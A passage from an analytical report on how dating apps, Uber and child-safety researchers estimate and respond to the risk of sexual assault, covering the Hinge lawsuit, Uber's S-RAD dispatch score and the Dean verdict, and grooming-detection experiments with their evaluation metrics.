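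A much larger Australian survey, *Sexual harassment, aggression and violence victimisation* (Wolbers, Boxall and colleagues, 2022), questioned 9,987 users of dating apps and sites for the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body. Nearly three-quarters had experienced some form of sexual violence, harassment or threat through an app. The institute's summary, *New research shows prolific use of dating apps to facilitate sexual violence*, specifies that this was over the previous five years, and that for one in three the abuse happened in person. The three-quarters figure is very broad because the survey's categories run from abusive language and unsolicited pictures to stalking and physical violence, as *Dating App Safety Among Older Women in Australia*, a later study of safety videos, notes.

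Neither study can show whether meeting through an app is riskier than meeting another way. The Utah researchers counted assaults but not dates that ended without one. The Australian researchers surveyed only app users, so they had no comparison group. A person who reports one assault in five years may also have been on one date or a hundred. Apps could account for a large number of assaults simply because so many people now meet through them. The plaintiffs assert that most violent sexual predators who are not in prison use dating apps, which goes far beyond this evidence.

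Match Group is in a better position to estimate the risk. Sentinel holds the reports, and since 2018 Hinge has asked members to confirm privately whether they met a match, which gives at least a partial count of meetings. The estimate would be too low because many victims never report, but it could show whether the risk was rising and which apps were worse. In April 2021 the company's safety team wrote on a slide that its ban categories couldn't tell people what they most wanted to know, which was whether a date was likely to end in harm. Match Group promised a public report on harm in 2020 and still hasn't published one.

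### What the safeguards do

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Mobile dating applications and sexual and violent offending* (2020) concluded that most safety features left users to protect themselves. Several newer features still do, and hardly anyone has measured whether any of them reduces assaults.

Face checks have the best reported results. New Tinder users must now record a video selfie, which software compares with their profile photographs. Match Group told the congressional investigators that pilots of this tool, Face Check, cut users' contact with scam accounts by 70% in the United States. That figure comes from the company and concerns people who pretend to be somebody else. The Markup doubts that the check would have stopped Matthews, since he never lied about who he was. It could have stopped him if Match Group had also compared his face with those of banned users. The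 plaintiffs list this comparison among the safer designs they say were available. Match Group would have to keep the facial data of people it had banned, which raises a privacy question, but it has the strongest reason to recognise those people.

Match Group offered low-cost background checks on Tinder from 2022 through a startup called Garbo, until the partnership collapsed in the summer of 2023. A background check would not have caught Matthews, because he had no criminal record. More than three-quarters of sexual assaults in the United States are never reported to the police, so a clean result is weak evidence that a man is safe, and it could do harm if a woman relies on it.

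Message warnings come earlier, while users are still chatting. Tinder asks users "Are you sure?" when its software detects an offensive draft, and said in 2021 that the prompt had reduced inappropriate messages by more than 10% in early tests. Bumble, a rival, asks a woman who types her phone number into a chat whether she is comfortable sharing it. Neither prompt would have helped much against Matthews, whose dates mostly describe him as charming until they had a drink with him.

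Match Group now has a date-sharing feature that lets friends follow a meeting by phone. One of the plaintiffs had the equivalent in October 2022. Her friends knew whom she was meeting and checked her location three times that evening. The map showed her at Matthews's home, and she didn't answer their messages. As with the AirTag in Thongbue Wongbandue's jacket, the people watching could see where she was but not what was happening to her. Date sharing would need an agreed next step, such as a friend calling the venue or the police if the user misses a check-in.

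The easiest improvement may be to let women report a man after either person has "unmatched" the other. According to the complaint, when someone unmatches on Hinge, the profile, the conversation and the option to report him in the app disappear for both people. One plaintiff alleges that Matthews unmatched her immediately after the assault. Another unmatched him herself. Hinge also asks anyone reporting an incident outside the app for the exact name, age, biography and photographs on the profile, which she can no longer see. Bumble notifies a woman when a man unmatches her and offers her the chance to report him. Hinge could keep a hidden copy of recent matches so that women could still report them, with almost no effect on users who haven't assaulted anyone.

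### Laws that require a report or a warning

Colorado passed a law in June 2024 because of the Matthews case. According to The Markup, the law requires dating companies to tell the state attorney general what safety measures they take, but not how many users report a rape or assault. The attorney general could therefore learn that Hinge bans rapists without learning how often they return.

Australia first relied on the industry to regulate itself. The Department of Social Services' *Dating app users vulnerable to sexual violence* set out the government's expectation that platforms provide accessible reporting, support victims and hold perpetrators accountable. The companies, including Match Group, then wrote a voluntary code, which took effect in October 2024. It commits them to detecting harm, acting against users who break the rules, and publishing the number of Australian accounts they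 close. That number is more informative than Colorado's list of measures, but it would include Matthews's first two bans as successes.

The federal Romance Scam Prevention Act, which President Trump signed on 20 October 2026, requires a dating service to notify anyone who has communicated with a user it bans for fraud (Shiel, 2026, *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*). It covers only fraud, so it does not require a service to warn a woman that the man she is about to meet has been banned over a rape report.

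A ban for fraud often rests on evidence in the company's own records, such as many profiles using the same script, while a rape report is usually one person's account of what happened in private. If Hinge wrongly told dozens of women that a man was a rapist, it would seriously harm him and might face a defamation suit. Even a ban can lead to a lawsuit. EconoTimes' *Hinge Faces Proposed $1.7 Billion Suit Over Alleged Unexplained Male-User Bans* reports that a man sued in New York in November 2026, alleging that Hinge removed his account without giving a reason and rejected his appeal.

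A more careful notice could state only that Hinge had closed the account under its safety rules, and give a helpline number and a link for reporting. Such a notice in September 2020 would have reached the plaintiff whom Matthews allegedly assaulted ten days before the first report. She had felt embarrassed about how the date went and texted him that she didn't want to see him again. The notice might have helped her recognise what had happened to her and report it while there was still evidence. It wouldn't have protected the women he met later through new accounts, who needed the ban to keep him off the app.

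### Suing over the match

The main obstacle to the women's suit is Section 230, which protects services from liability as the publisher of what their users post. Carrie Goldberg, one of the women's lawyers, has already lost a case because of it. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, the former boyfriend of her client, Matthew Herrick, had impersonated him on Grindr, a gay dating app, and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it couldn't keep an abusive user out. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held that his claims rested on the profiles the former boyfriend had written. The court added that matching and location features were neutral tools, available to good and bad users alike.

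In *A.M. v. Omegle*, by contrast, a federal judge in Oregon allowed the plaintiff's design claims to proceed in 2022. Omegle paired strangers at random for video chats, and it paired an 11-year-old girl with a man in his late thirties, who then coerced her into sending him sexual images for years. The judge reasoned that Omegle could have avoided pairing children with adults without reviewing or deleting anything its users had said, because the pairing came before the conversation. Omegle settled and closed in November 2023.

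The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in Oregon, took a narrower view in *Doe v. Grindr* in February 2025. A 15-year-old boy had joined Grindr by claiming to be an adult, and four men he met there raped him within four days. The court held that a duty not to match children with adults would require Grindr to monitor what users posted. It also held that the app's matching features existed to help users communicate, and it did not treat an introduction as the company's own act.

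The Denver plaintiffs need that idea, or something close to it. Matthews's profile was apparently accurate, and he could lawfully say that he was a doctor who liked hiking. The plaintiffs object to Hinge recommending him to them after one of its members had reported him, rather than to anything he wrote. They stress that none of the safer designs they propose requires anyone to monitor content.

Their case differs from *Doe v. Grindr* because Hinge already had an email about Matthews, whereas Grindr would have had to find out that the boy was lying about his age. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim against a modelling website whose owner allegedly knew that two men were using it to lure and rape women. The owner hadn't learned this from anything posted on the site and could have warned members without changing any user's content. A recommendation may also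 count as the company's own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendation of a dangerous video to a child was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect it.

Match Group has a good defense, because keeping Matthews off Hinge would mean removing his profile and refusing his next one, and Section 230 covers decisions about what to publish or take down. Herrick also complained that Grindr had ignored repeated reports about a particular user, and he lost. The women can reply that Herrick was harmed by false profiles rather than by an introduction, but a judge may find that distinction weak, since Hinge introduces people by showing them profiles. A failure-to-warn claim avoids this problem better than a claim over the bans, because Hinge could have sent a warning without removing any profiles.

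Even without Section 230, the women must show that Match Group owed them a duty. They argue that it had a special relationship with them as customers, the kind of relationship on which the *Tarasoff* ruling was based. Courts have been sceptical. Mary Kay Beckman was stabbed repeatedly by a man she had met on Match.com. Under *Internet Brands*, Section 230 did not bar her claim, but she lost because the courts found no special relationship that obliged the site to warn her. The Denver women have stronger facts than Beckman did, because Hinge gave a written assurance that Matthews would stay off the app permanently.

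That assurance went to the woman who reported him, who is not one of the six original plaintiffs. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue over a company's specific promise to remove fake profiles of her, but warned that a general monitoring policy wouldn't be enough. The plaintiffs rely on Hinge's published principles, such as protecting members "against known threats", which look more like a general policy. The woman who reported him would have a much simpler claim over the broken promise.

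The defendants have filed two motions to dismiss, according to *Hinge and Match Group File Motions to Dismiss Lawsuit* (May 2026), a post by Dormer Harpring, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. One motion relies on a clause in the apps' terms of use that sends disputes to Dallas, Texas. Where the case is heard could affect its outcome. Colorado has abolished the time limit for civil suits over sexual misconduct, including suits against companies, and the women sued almost six years after the first of these assaults. Lower federal courts' readings of Section 230 don't bind Colorado's state courts, so a Denver judge could follow *Omegle*. The Texas Supreme Court, by contrast, held in 2021 that Section 230 barred negligence and product claims against Facebook by girls whom traffickers had contacted there, although it let their claims under a state trafficking law continue.

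The Denver women can expect a public court because Match Group told Congress in 2024 that it wouldn't force people with sexual assault claims into arbitration, which is private. The estate of a 16-year-old girl is still fighting an arbitration order in its case against Grindr, according to Law360's *Grindr Says Arbitration Order In Teen Death Suit Was Proper*. A man aged 35 allegedly lured her to his home through Grindr, then tortured and killed her. C.A. Goldberg, PLLC now lists nine women as clients in the Matthews suit, where the motions to dismiss are the latest reported step.

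## Uber: a risk score for each pairing of rider and driver

Uber, the ride-hailing company, estimates whether pairing a rider with a driver might end in a sexual assault before it sends the driver, whereas Hinge's software predicted whether two people would like each other. The rider and driver have usually not communicated when Uber pairs them, so this case begins with a match rather than a conversation. It is still relevant because the public hardly ever sees records of a company scoring the danger of a meeting before arranging it. Much of Uber's record became public because thousands of passengers sued.

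### How the score works

According to *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on sealed court records, Uber's data scientists reported in 2016 that safety incidents were rare but predictable. By 2017 they were building a model with 43 predictors, including feedback about a "creepy driver", earlier safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup. The resulting system, Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), scores the possible pairings of a rider with nearby drivers, and Uber's dispatch software weighs the scores along with distance and the number of drivers and riders in the area. Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, writes in *Uber's record on safety is clear* that if a new rider requests a late-night trip from a nightlife district, for example, the software may favour a driver with long experience of such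 trips and good feedback.

Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent* reports testimony from a January 2026 trial in Phoenix that scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on the place, the hour and how often the driver seeks work at night and on weekends. Uber treats frequently seeking work at those times as a warning sign because some of these drivers may be looking for easy victims. It sets a threshold for each city and time of day and can block trips that score above it.

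Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score ignores the driver's gender and past complaints against the driver. Yet Uber's internal documents describe the vast majority of offenders as men with low ratings and records of sexual misconduct complaints. Uber may have left out gender to avoid discriminating against men, and it handles complaints separately by warning or banning drivers. Without those two inputs, the score is probably better at identifying high-risk nights than dangerous drivers.

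Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018 and found that it "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on its basic service. That figure, the tool's recall, means little without the share of trips flagged, since a tool that flagged 15% of trips at random would also catch about 15% of the assaults. Uber's staff were impressed, and by 2022 the company was using S-RAD across the United States. Nilles credits it with cutting reports of sexual assault and misconduct by 10%, but doesn't explain how Uber separated the tool's effect from those of the pandemic and other safety features.

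### Jaylynn Dean's ride

In November 2023 Jaylynn Dean, who was 19 and about to graduate from flight attendant training, called an Uber to take her to her hotel in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was drunk. The driver had passed several background checks and had five-star ratings, according to ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial*. He ended the trip early in the app, stopped in a dark neighbourhood and, Dean says, raped her. Uber argued at trial that she had consented, though the driver conceded in his deposition that she could not have consented.

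S-RAD had scored the pairing at 0.81, above the late-night average for Phoenix, which had the highest rate of sexual assault of any US city where Uber operates. The Independent reports that some records showed Uber had flagged the ride as higher risk shortly before pickup, particularly because Dean was a woman travelling alone at night. Uber did not tell her about the risk, and Wong testified that giving riders the score wouldn't be practical. When the trip ended early, Uber's software sent Dean a message asking whether she was all right, but she didn't see it.

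Either 0.81 was below Uber's threshold for Phoenix at that hour, or Uber sent the driver anyway. The second is possible because Uber acknowledged in an internal 2024 document that the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk".

### Why 0.81 is not an 81% chance

Simmons Hanly Conroy, one of the law firms representing Dean, describes S-RAD in *$8.5 Million Verdict Awarded in Uber Sexual Assault Case* as calculating the risk of a sexual assault on every ride. A juror could easily take that to mean Uber thought an assault was more likely than not. Wong testified that this reading would be misleading, and Uber's incident figures support him.

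A score of 0.81 probably does not mean an 81% chance of a serious assault. Between 2017 and 2022, passengers and drivers filed 12,522 reports of assault in the five most serious categories that Uber publishes, or about 2,100 a year. If the score were a literal probability of such an assault, 2,600 trips scoring 0.81 would account for a year's reports. Uber provides about a billion trips a year in the United States, and far more than 2,600 of them must score above the late-night average for Phoenix.

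A score can rank trips correctly without being a probability. Developers who train a model to predict very rare events often use data in which those events are far more common than in real life, because otherwise the model learns little about them. This inflates the scores but can leave their order intact. To interpret 0.81, a jury would need to know what share of that night's trips scored as high, and how often trips with such scores ended in an assault. Courthouse News doesn't report either figure.

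### Where to set the threshold

Uber's figures give a real base rate to replace the invented one in the worked example at the start of this report. Nilles puts US trips from 2017 to 2022 at 6.3 billion, so 12,522 serious reports come to about 1 for every 500,000 trips. That rate includes assaults on drivers by passengers but not unreported assaults.

Dean's lawyer suggested to Wong that Uber could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores. The first row below assumes this is true and applies it to a billion trips a year, with 2,000 serious assaults among them. The second row uses the 15% from the Los Angeles test and assumes that the tool flagged only 1% of trips. The third is a guess at what an even stricter threshold might achieve. Both assumptions favor the software.

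| Trips flagged | Share of serious assaults caught | Flagged trips a year | Serious assaults among them | Harmless trips for each assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 50% | 100 million | 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 15% | 10 million | 300 | about 33,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 1 million | 100 | about 10,000 |

Even if victims report only one assault in ten, the first row still has about 10,000 harmless trips for each assault. The base rate is much higher if every kind of report counts, from flirting to rape. Steel found 400,181 trips with such reports over the six years, about 1 in 16,000. If the top 10% of scores included half of those, about 1 flagged trip in 3,000 would lead to a report of some kind. Nilles says that about 75% of these reports were less serious, and that Uber hadn't audited them.

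The harm done by acting on a flag depends on what Uber blocks. If it refuses the ride, the rider has to get home some other way, and Nilles warns that people would drive drunk or walk home unsafely. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove drunk about 147 million times in 2018. Drunk-driving crashes killed about 10,500 people that year, or about one for every 14,000 drunk drives. At the top-10% threshold, if one in seven of the refused riders drove drunk instead, one person would die on the road for each serious assault that Uber prevented. One in seven is probably too high, since many riders don't have a car with them, but refusing 100 million rides would still do a lot of harm.

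Uber could instead refuse only the pairing and send another driver. This usually delays the rider by a few minutes, but it prevents much less. The place and hour add the same risk whichever driver comes, so a different driver removes only the part of the risk that varies between drivers. That may be why Uber claims a 10% reduction from better matching while Dean's lawyer spoke of 50% from blocking.

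A strict threshold would also hurt drivers. Many people drive on weekend nights because demand is high, and they would lose work because a few predators drive then too. A critic of Uber's patents for related software told The Intercept (2021) that an error there costs a driver their livelihood, whereas an error in advertising shows somebody the wrong ad.

### Warnings, cameras and women drivers

A warning on each high-scoring trip would have the same problem. A woman who often goes out at night might see dozens without incident and would learn to ignore them. Dean might not have noticed one, since she missed the message during her ride.

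Uber could have published the general pattern instead. It knew that attacks cluster late at night and at weekends, often after a pickup near a bar, and that drunk passengers are especially vulnerable. Steel reports that executives left this out of Uber's safety reports after a presentation warned of "serious business implications" such as fewer users at peak times. Nilles says Uber didn't want to push people into driving drunk or walking. That is a fair reason not to tell people to avoid Uber at night, but Uber could have advised them to share their trip with a friend or turn on audio recording.

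Cameras don't require Uber to predict which trips are risky. By 2017 its staff had found that cameras recording by default would be feasible and cost-effective and would probably reduce misconduct, and that the possibility of being recorded deterred people even when the camera was off. Uber decided not to require cameras, largely because it classifies its drivers as independent contractors and avoids treating them like employees, according to internal communications. Nilles says that practical problems and privacy mattered as much. Uber lets drivers record video if they choose, so a driver who is a danger to passengers can choose not to. Mandatory cameras would film a billion trips a year, most of them uneventful. That would be a real loss of privacy, though Uber could keep the recordings encrypted until somebody made a report.

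Uber also found that matching women passengers with women drivers made rides much safer for both. It introduced the option in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but delayed it in the United States because it feared a political backlash and discrimination suits, which it thought could cost over $100 million. Executives approved an American pilot for November 2024, then postponed it days after Donald Trump's election. In July 2025 Uber announced tests of the option in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit. Nilles says the company needed time to work through the cultural and legal issues and to build a reliable service. Dean's lawyers argued that the app was defective in 2023 because it lacked both this option and compulsory cameras. Only about a fifth of Uber's American drivers are women, so many riders who chose the option would have to wait longer or accept a male driver.

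The score could be more useful for deciding which rides to watch closely. In December 2023 a woman in Houston reported that her driver had raped her after a 22-minute trip stretched to about five hours. Uber's software detected the detours and stops and tried to contact her three times, but she didn't respond and nobody at Uber followed up. The driver already had two complaints for inappropriate comments. A long unexplained stop is rare, and it is much stronger evidence of danger than anything Uber knows before pickup. When a high-scoring ride makes such a stop, an Uber employee could call the passenger, then the police if she doesn't answer. Dean's early drop-off would have been harder to catch, because many trips end early for ordinary reasons.

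Uber could also give more weight to past complaints. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, the congresswoman Debbie Dingell (2026) asked why only Uber's service for teenagers excludes drivers with any report of sexual misconduct. If that rule covered all trips, one false report could end a driver's work for Uber, and the company says some passengers invent complaints to get refunds. Uber could instead bar these drivers only from late-night trips, a rule that needs no prediction. Uber, like Match Group with its central database of reported users, had information about individuals that it didn't use when introducing them to strangers.

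### What the juries decided

The first trial, in a California state court in San Francisco, concerned a ride in 2016, before S-RAD existed. On 30 September 2025 the jury found that Uber had been negligent in protecting the passenger but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in her harm (*Uber Found Not Liable in First US Trial*, Claims Journal). The judge had already ruled that Uber could not be liable for drivers' intentional wrongs (Advocate, a trial lawyers' magazine, 2025), so her claim depended on the company's own conduct.

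Dean's case was the first of the federal test trials, known as bellwethers, which help both sides estimate what thousands of similar suits are worth. On 5 February 2026 the Phoenix jury awarded her $8.5 million, but none of the roughly $120 million she had sought in punitive damages. It rejected her claims of negligence and design defect, but held Uber liable for the driver's conduct through apparent agency. Under this rule, a company is liable for someone if its conduct gave the customer good reason to think that he worked for it, whatever his contract says. One juror told Courthouse News, in *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*, that Uber's own social media refers to "your Uber driver", so Dean's belief was easy to understand. The rule poses little risk to dating apps such as Hinge, because users don't think that their dates work for the app.

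The same juror said the jury found Uber not negligent because the driver had no obvious red flags when Uber hired him. That reason concerns his hiring, not whether Uber should have sent him to Dean that night. The score therefore seems to have played little part in the outcome, although JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* notes that the jurors knew about it.

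In the Charlotte, North Carolina, case, the plaintiff said that a driver had grabbed her inner thigh and asked whether he could "keep her". She dropped her negligence and design claims before trial. The federal judge, Charles Breyer, ruled that Uber was a common carrier under state law, like a taxi company or an airline, and so was responsible for its driver's conduct. McAvoy (2026), in *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior*, reports that the jury only had to decide whether the incident happened, which the driver denied. On 20 April 2026 it awarded her $5,000. Uber called the sum a return to reality. Plaintiffs' lawyers stressed that Uber had picked the case and still lost.

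Uber disputes both federal results. In March it asked Breyer to throw out the Phoenix verdict, arguing that Arizona law doesn't allow this kind of liability (Law360's *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al* (2026)). Its lawyers also say that Breyer misinterpreted North Carolina's common carrier law. Breyer said the trials had given no clear guidance on whether Uber was negligent, according to *Updates From the Consolidated MDL*, a summary by the litigation-services firm Verus. The next trial, over a Texas woman's allegation about a ride in 2020, might have clarified this. Uber settled that case less than 48 hours after jury selection, as the plaintiffs' lawyers announced on 2 October in PR Newswire's *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case* (2026).

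More than 3,000 federal suits remained in the spring. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Jury Finds Uber Liable for $8.5M in Rape Case* (2026) cited an estimate that Uber could pay over $500 million if juries kept siding with passengers. That is several times the amount Uber feared it might pay for offering women a choice of driver.

### Does measuring the risk create a duty to act on it?

In a negligence suit, a risk score helps the plaintiff show that the company could foresee the harm. Uber says S-RAD can reduce incidents overall but can't reliably predict what will happen on any one trip. The arithmetic supports that, but it doesn't defeat the claim. A hotel has to fence its pool even though it doesn't know which guest will drown. Uber can foresee around 2,000 serious reports a year and knows roughly when and where the incidents will happen. That is a good argument for precautions on every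 risky ride, such as cameras, but a weak argument that Uber should have refused Dean's ride.

A passenger would have a better claim about an individual ride if Uber could have sent a driver with a much lower score who was only a few minutes further away. Sending the riskier driver to save time would look careless, however unlikely an assault was. Uber's dispatch records should show which other drivers were available on the night of Dean's ride.

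If courts treated every high score as a duty to block the trip, a company would be legally safer if it never calculated one. After any assault, a lawyer could point to the trip's score and argue that the threshold should have been lower. The Phoenix verdict offers some reassurance so far, because the jury knew about the 0.81 score and still found no negligence. Plaintiffs have also criticised Uber for not measuring risk. Breyer summarised their claim, in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that in its early years the company never studied or planned for the risk of sexual assault.

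Apparent agency and common carrier rules give Uber a much better incentive, because it has to pay for an assault whether or not it knew of the danger. A score that helps prevent assaults therefore saves it money. The rules also weaken Uber's reason for refusing to require cameras, since keeping its distance from drivers didn't protect it from liability in Phoenix or Charlotte. Uber would still save on wages and benefits by keeping drivers as contractors. These rules vary by state, and Florida and Texas, for example, have exempted ride-hailing companies from common carrier liability.

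Uber's record suggests that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity discourages companies from publishing data more than from collecting it. Uber tracked 21 categories of sexual misconduct and published figures for five. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that as of June 2026 the ride-hailing companies it examined had not reported their assault figures for 2023 to 2025.

Legislators could encourage candour by keeping internal safety research out of lawsuits, as many American states do for hospitals' reviews of medical errors. But that would have kept the 0.81 score from Dean's jury, and most of what the public knows about S-RAD came out through the litigation. Legislators could avoid that problem by requiring every ride-hailing company to publish its assault figures each year, by hour and type of pickup, which would also make it illegal for a company not to collect them.

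## Detecting child grooming in chats: the experiments and their use by platforms

Uber's software scores a meeting that both people have asked for. The company behind a game or messaging app for children has the harder task of noticing, while two people are only chatting, that one of them is an adult preparing to abuse the other. This preparation, in which the adult builds the child's trust, is called grooming. The abuse may happen online, through images or video, or in a physical encounter. Researchers have worked for well over a decade on software that recognises grooming in text, and at least one large platform now runs such software on billions of messages a day.

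### What the software looks for

Much of this research is based on luring communication theory, which Loreen Olson and colleagues published in 2007 to explain how abusers draw children in. They describe an offender who gains access to a child and builds trust, at first through ordinary conversation. In what they call a cycle of entrapment, the offender then exploits that trust by getting the child used to sexual subjects, isolating the child from parents and friends, and moving towards physical contact. Other researchers use a six-stage scheme by Rachel O'Connell. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scheme, whose last stage is a proposal to meet.

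To turn the theory into training data, India McGhee and colleagues took 155 grooming chats and labelled messages as exchanges of personal information, grooming or approach. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) explain why software needs the whole sequence of messages. In the early phase a grooming chat looks much like any other, and later it can still resemble a consensual conversation between teenagers or between adults. A combination of signs is more telling, such as sexual talk together with an age gap and an interest in how the child gets on with their parents.

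The theory is therefore least useful during trust-building, when a warning would help most. The child may also not see the other person as a stranger. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that teenagers mostly receive unwanted sexual approaches from people who seem harmless or whom they already know, and that grooming can take from a few days to several years.

### How often it ends in a meeting

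There is no reliable figure for this, but surveys show that grooming itself is fairly common. *StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 American study in which 5.4% of young people had experienced grooming by an adult online. Zhang and colleagues cite 20% for the much broader category of minors who have received any online sexual solicitation from an adult.

Two older American studies give very different impressions of how many of these contacts lead to a meeting. In a survey of 1,501 internet users aged 10 to 17, published in 2000, about one in five had received an unwanted sexual solicitation in the past year, and none of the solicitations had led to sexual contact. Janis Wolak and colleagues then studied cases in which the police had made an arrest for a sex crime that began online, and found that the offender and the child had met in about three-quarters of them. The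 police mostly hear about cases that have already progressed far, and the survey was too small to catch many of the worst ones, so the true share is very uncertain.

Wolak and colleagues also found that most of the offenders did not hide that they were adults interested in sex, and that many of the children felt attached to them. Telling a child that the other person is an adult may therefore do little to protect the child, much as the AI label on Big sis Billie did little to protect Thongbue Wongbandue.

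Most meetings between young people who got to know each other online are harmless. In the 2010 EU Kids Online survey of about 25,000 European children aged 9 to 16, about 9% had met an online contact in person during the past year, and about one in nine of those said something about the meeting had bothered them. Software that flagged every plan to meet would therefore mostly flag teenagers who were making friends.

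### PAN 2012 and the scores near 99%

Most of the early experiments used data from one competition run by PAN, which organises contests in text analysis. Entrants were given chat logs and asked to identify the predators and the lines that revealed them (PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012)). The test set contained 155,128 conversations among more than 218,000 users, of whom 254 were predators. The winning team named 204 users, 200 of them correctly, and missed the other 54 predators.

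Later systems did slightly better. Liu, Suen and Ormandjieva (2017), in *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators*, reported 99.43% accuracy at picking out suspicious conversations. Their full system found 206 of the 254 predators and missed the other 48, without wrongly flagging anyone else.

Accuracy is a poor measure when almost all conversations are innocent. Only about 2% of the test conversations involved a predator, so a program that never raised an alarm would be about 98% accurate. It would also classify 99.9% of users correctly, but it would catch no predators. In real traffic, the share of conversations involving a predator is far lower than 2%.

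A bigger problem is that the grooming conversations came from Perverted-Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms to help the police convict offenders. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, point out that a volunteer couldn't send pictures or appear on camera, and probably didn't answer as a child would. Offenders who want quick results tend to drop a target who doesn't comply and try another, so the collection contains very few such offenders. A system trained on it therefore learns to recognise patient offenders talking to adults who are posing as children.

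Lykousas and Patsakis also suspect that some of the software partly learned to tell websites apart rather than to detect grooming. The innocent chats came from different websites than the grooming chats, and several teams didn't remove features typical of each site. Vogt and colleagues add that the grooming chats lack the threats and extortion found in real cases and, because of their age, contain no emoji.

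Researchers can't easily replace the data, because in many countries it is illegal to possess real sexual conversations with children outside a criminal investigation. Platforms have these conversations but rarely share them.

### Raising the alarm before the harm

The PAN task was forensic, since entrants sorted conversations that had already ended. Vogt and colleagues redefined it as prevention. Their software reads a chat from the beginning, one message at a time, and decides after each message whether to raise an alarm. It can never declare an ongoing chat safe, because an offender might wait before starting to groom.

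The PANC dataset combines 497 full-length chats between offenders and decoys with innocent segments from PAN 2012. The accompanying detector, based on the language model BERT, classifies the latest 50 messages at a time. It raises an alarm only when enough of its last ten results were suspicious, so a single odd exchange doesn't trigger it.

An early alarm is worth more than a late one, but an early detector also has less to go on. Vogt and colleagues combined the two considerations in the latency-weighted F1 score. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low:

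F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each correct alarm then receives a penalty that depends on *l*, the number of messages the detector had read when it raised the alarm:

penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

speed = 1 − the median penalty

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

An alarm at the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 as the alarm gets later. The constant *p* sets how fast the penalty grows. The labelled chats typically contained 20 grooming messages by message 90, so Vogt and colleagues set the penalty to 0.5 at that message, which gives *p* = ln 3 ÷ 89, or about 0.0123.

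Their best detector had an F1 of 0.89, and its median alarm came at message 18. The exponent is −0.0123 × 17 = −0.21, and e^(−0.21) is 0.81, so the penalty is −1 + 2 ÷ 1.81 = 0.10 and the speed is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Multiplying the F1 by the speed gives a score of 0.80. The published score is 0.81 because it averages three training runs. With the same F1 and a median alarm at message 90, the score would have been about 0.45.

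The choice of *p* is a value judgment. Message 90 is a reasonable deadline for the slow offenders in these chats, but a faster offender could propose a meeting long before then.

### The 2025 study of single messages

An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* that earlier detectors had learned from labels that were too crude. If every part of a grooming chat is labelled "grooming", the software learns to treat greetings and small talk as dangerous. The team instead used the labels on individual messages, counting grooming and approach as risky and exchanges of personal information as harmless.

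The researchers trained one model to predict these labels directly. They then trained a further version by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives rewards. This version gained more points for an early alarm on a risky message than for a late one, and lost points for an alarm on a harmless message. It gained a point for raising no alarm in an innocent chat and lost one for raising none in a grooming chat.

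The test set had 69 grooming chats and 11,733 innocent ones. The table gives the results, with precision and recall counted by chat. The last column uses a stricter measure from An and colleagues that credits an alarm only if it falls on a risky message.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Latency-weighted F1, by chat | Latency-weighted F1, by message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues' design, BERT-large | 0.217 | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.034 |
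| Vogt and colleagues' design, BERT-base | 0.215 | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.062 |
| Vogt and colleagues' design, MobileBERT | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.156 | 0.025 |
| Trained on message labels | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.489 | 0.211 |
| Message labels plus reinforcement learning | 0.548 | 0.986 | 0.401 | 0.365 |

The new models scored 0.489 and 0.401 when measured by chat, roughly twice the scores of the older designs. On average, the reinforcement-learning version raised its alarm within the first fifth of a conversation. Grooming chats in the test set averaged about 2,050 messages, so the alarm could still come about 400 messages in, when a child may be quite attached to the other person.

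The stricter measure reverses the ranking of the two new models, and I think its value depends on why a detector raises an alarm early. The older BERT-base design raised nearly half its alarms on messages unrelated to grooming. An early alarm would be useful to the child if the detector had picked up a real but subtle sign. But if it had picked up a quirk of the website, the detector would be useless anywhere else, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong with the flagged message.

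BERT-base scored 0.81 in 2021 and 0.244 in 2025, mostly because grooming made up about 11% of the test material in 2021 and only 0.6% in 2025. The model wrongly flagged a little over 2% of innocent chats in both tests, but with so little grooming to find in the second, its precision fell from 0.82 to 0.215. Precision would fall much further on a real platform, where grooming is rarer still.

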